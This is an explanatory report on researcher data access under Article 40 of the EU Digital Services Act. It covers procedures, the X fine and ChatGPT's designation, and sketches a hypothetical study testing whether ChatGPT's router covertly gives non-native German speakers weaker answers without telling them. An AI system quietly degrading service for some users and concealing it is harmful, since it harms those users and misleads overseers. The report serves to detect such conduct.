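Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives independent researchers a right to data from the largest online services. Researchers who obtain non-public data must publish their results free of charge, whereas regulators keep most of what they learn about a company confidential. An academic who suspects that a chatbot gives immigrants worse answers could therefore, in principle, analyse the company's own records and publish the findings.

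The right applies only to designated services, as the European Commission (2025) confirms in its guidance for researchers. That excludes a tax chatbot with a few million users. ChatGPT became a designated service on 31 August 2026, but its duties under Article 40 have not started.

### Public and non-public data

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see in a service's interface, such as posts on X. It has applied since 2023, and researchers apply directly to the company. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as the results of a company's internal experiments. To get this data, a researcher must convince a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, to approve her as a "vetted researcher" and request the data on her behalf. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough.

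Under both provisions, the research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include discrimination. Vetted researchers can also study whether a company's measures against those risks work.

### From application to data

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for accessing non-public data. Each designated company must publish a catalogue of data that researchers may request. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers can ask for data it leaves out.

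The researcher opens an account on the Commission's online portal and applies to the coordinator either in her own country or in the country where the company has its EU base. Her own coordinator can only give an initial assessment. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, the coordinator in the company's base country makes the decision. For most large platforms, that is the Irish coordinator.

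A researcher applying for access has to prove that she belongs to a research organisation, such as a university, and has no commercial interest in the project. She also has to disclose her funding, explain why she needs each kind of data for the chosen period, and show that she can keep it secure. She must commit to making the results available to the public free of charge.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with a deadline and the conditions of access, and publishes a summary on the portal. The company can ask for an amendment on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would create a significant risk to the security of its service or to confidential information such as trade secrets. With any such request, it must propose another way to meet the purpose of the original request. Commercial considerations can justify stricter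 conditions of access, but not automatic refusal.

If the coordinator rejects the amendment, the company can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and mediation can't force it to change its decision. In Ireland, a company that thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal under the Broadcasting Act as soon as it receives the request, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

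| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Company asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Up to 40 working days |

A company that used every step of the procedure could make the researcher wait nearly eight months, even without an extension or a court case. The delegated act doesn't require the company to preserve the data in the meantime, so some logs may no longer exist when she gets access.

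The coordinator can require a researcher to analyse sensitive data in a secure environment from which she cannot remove it. The company must also supply the documents she needs to understand the data, such as codebooks, which explain each field, and changelogs, which record software changes.

### No approvals by September 2026

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Most applicants wanted data from social media platforms, and the topics included AI features. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that, according to a Commission official, nobody had yet obtained any data.

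By mid-September, coordinators had still approved no requests for non-public data, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises the talk.

One of the first requests came from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems. It asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in early September, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted-researcher access. But AlgorithmWatch's own article describes only a request, and Weller's statement suggests that the group was still waiting.

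Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their failed application for TikTok data in *If at first you don’t succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts, records of how people had shared them outside the app, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied to the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened, and the Irish coordinator refused the application on 19 February 2026.

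The application failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved its status as researchers, partly because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. It had also said too little about its independence from commercial interests, its security measures, its reasons for choosing the data and period, and how it would publish results without breaching data protection law.

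Goanta and Iamnitchi had followed the Article 40 debate closely, and two of the team had taken part in a pilot on how to implement it. They concluded that applying for data is a legal procedure in which a university needs its lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, though they accept that such sensitive data calls for strict safeguards. A small charity that represents immigrants will seldom have these staff, so it would probably need to partner with a university.

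The Irish coordinator refused the application before TikTok had to respond. Because no application has been approved, no one can tell how often companies will object to a reasoned request or how coordinators will treat claims of trade secrecy.

### The fine on X

The rules on public data have produced a clearer result. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA, and attributed €40 million of it to the obstacles X had put in researchers' way. The other violations concerned X's advertising archive and its paid blue checkmarks, which eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* describes as an unlawful design practice.

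Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains the Commission's findings. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. It steered rejected applicants towards paid access, which gave anyone paying at least $5,000 a month the same data it was refusing to researchers.

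The Commission decided that researchers who want public data don't need to belong to an institution or live in the EU. It also held that X can't ban eligible researchers from scraping (copying public data with software). Researchers don't have to ask permission first, though a platform may block them until they show they qualify. This reduces one of the legal risks for outside testers.

The Commission also interpreted systemic risk broadly. It accepted small studies and research on how people use a service, as well as data from outside the EU that help explain a risk inside it. A researcher could cite the decision to justify comparing Europeans with Americans, but it concerned public data, and a coordinator may be stricter about non-public data.

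X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. X also submitted an action plan promising free access, faster screening and an end to the scraping ban for eligible researchers. The European Commission gave X six months from July to carry out the plan, according to its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national coordinators, had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X would audit the changes.

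It is unclear how much the decision on X would help someone testing a chatbot. Posts on X are already public when a researcher collects them, but a chatbot's answer is normally visible only to the person who asked. If answers to a researcher's own questions count as publicly accessible data, OpenAI probably could not ban the researcher from automating matched requests to ChatGPT. Otherwise, Article 40(12) may cover little more than conversations that users have chosen to publish.

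### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI declared that ChatGPT had 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, over three times the threshold for designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission published this figure without endorsing how OpenAI had calculated it. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that the figure counts only those European users who use ChatGPT's search function.

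The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and that "returns results in any format". ChatGPT can search the web, and its written answers seem to count as a format. The argument against designation is that ChatGPT composes an answer instead of listing links, and that it often answers without searching. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the law should classify a service by its function, which would make ChatGPT a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, preferred to call it a hybrid of a search engine and a platform.

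Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine rather than a platform also affects OpenAI's liability. Under the DSA, platforms are hosting services, which are generally not liable for users' illegal content until they learn of it. The DSA doesn't specify whether search engines get similar protection. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI this protection.

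The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Stan thinks the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information and excludes the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure, because the Commission doesn't appear to have separated the two, and the chat function might be a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

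Someone investigating covert disadvantage would want the wider interpretation. If a router chooses a model for each question and that model decides whether to search the web, the router affects the search results, so there is a good case for including it. A user who got poor help with a cover letter, without any web search, would have a weaker argument that her conversation was covered.

The Commission says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Early reports gave other dates; MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), for example, gave the end of November. OpenAI's EU base is in Ireland, so the coordinator that refused the TikTok application will also decide on requests for ChatGPT's data.

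### A sample request for ChatGPT data

Suppose a university team suspects that ChatGPT's search function serves people worse if they write German as a second language. Its application might contain these entries:

| Part of the application | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Systemic risk | Discrimination on the ground of language |
| Question | When people ask about tax or benefits in non-native German, does ChatGPT use a weaker model or read fewer web pages? |
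| Sample | One search conversation on these topics from each of 40,000 randomly chosen accounts in Germany and Austria, February and March 2027 |
| Technical fields | Coded account number, time, subscription tier, interface language, model selected and used, number of web pages read, classifier result, intervention, experiment arm, notice to the user |
| Text | Questions and answers, with names and addresses removed but grammar unchanged |
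| Tests and documents | Results of A/B tests of the router, including any breakdown by language; changelog and codebook |
| Why public data are not enough | Outside tests can't show how often real customers get the weaker model |
| Security | Analysis in a secure environment, with no text leaving it |
| Publication | A free report with the analysis code and group totals, but no group smaller than 50 accounts |

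The right to non-discrimination in Article 34 comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids discrimination based on language, among other grounds. That right would cover free-tier customers less easily, though Article 34 also mentions consumer protection. A competitor that believed ChatGPT was sabotaging its staff could not itself apply for data access, because of its commercial interest.

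The team can justify a sample of 40,000 accounts with a calculation. If 10% of the questions are in non-native German, and the software sends 12% of those and 10% of the others to a weaker model, a study needs about 23,000 accounts for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The larger sample would allow for mistakes in judging who is a native speaker, since it could still detect the gap if those mistakes shrank it to 1.5 percentage points.

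The timing is also deliberate. If the team applies in early February, OpenAI will probably not hear of the request until the coordinator sends it, perhaps in late May. The sample period will be over by then, so OpenAI can't treat users better in anticipation of the research. But by then users, or OpenAI's routine deletion, may have removed some of the records.

### What counts as data

OpenAI could object that some of these items are not "data", a word that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, analysed companies' comments on a draft of the delegated act and the catalogues they later published. Amazon and Booking.com wanted to limit the term to raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to sharing raw data. Meta argued that companies should not have to create new data, for example by building new logging tools.

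The final text favours researchers on some of these points. Its introductory recitals list A/B test results, data used to personalise recommendations, and changelogs for content moderation among the data researchers can request. These are only examples, and recitals don't bind companies the way articles do, but OpenAI would struggle to argue that test results are excluded altogether. Annabell found that the online fashion shop Zalando already included A/B tests in its catalogue. Other companies mostly listed numerical measures or linked to existing datasets, and Weller called the catalogues superficial.

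Meta's objection is the most serious for a claim of covert disadvantage. If the software never recorded that it had weakened an answer, the company can truthfully say it doesn't have the data. The same applies if nobody broke down the results of a router experiment by language, though the team could then try to make that comparison from the individual records, if the company had kept them.

A trade-secret objection should be easier to deal with. OpenAI might reasonably fear that exact classifier scores would help people evade its safety filters. It could replace each score with "above" or "below" the threshold, or let the team see the scores only in the secure environment. Either way, the team could still count how often the software intervened.

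### How much the team could prove

The team could use the technical fields to prove that real customers were treated differently, on a larger scale than volunteers' screenshots allow. To prove a disadvantage, the team would also need the text, so that tax advisers could grade the answers.

Evidence of a link to the class would be good but indirect. The team would have to compare questions of similar difficulty. A changelog would help if the gap appeared on the day OpenAI changed the router. To connect the writing style with immigrants, the team could ask volunteers about their background and, with their consent, match the replies to their records. The Commission wrote the delegated act partly to let researchers combine company data with other sources.

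The notice field could prove concealment in the weak sense if OpenAI had not disclosed the practice elsewhere. Internal experiment results could prove that OpenAI knew of a gap, but not why it left it in place. A vetted researcher can't demand an engineer's emails or question her under oath, and a changelog entry may read only "updated routing threshold".

A claimant could not simply take the team's data to court. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, says in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that researchers must use the data solely for their research. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that other scholars may be unable to check the findings, because a team can't share the underlying data. A judge might therefore give the published report less weight than an expert's analysis of records that both sides can examine. The report could still make a complaint plausible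 enough to proceed, or lead the Commission to use its powers to demand the documents that the team could not obtain.
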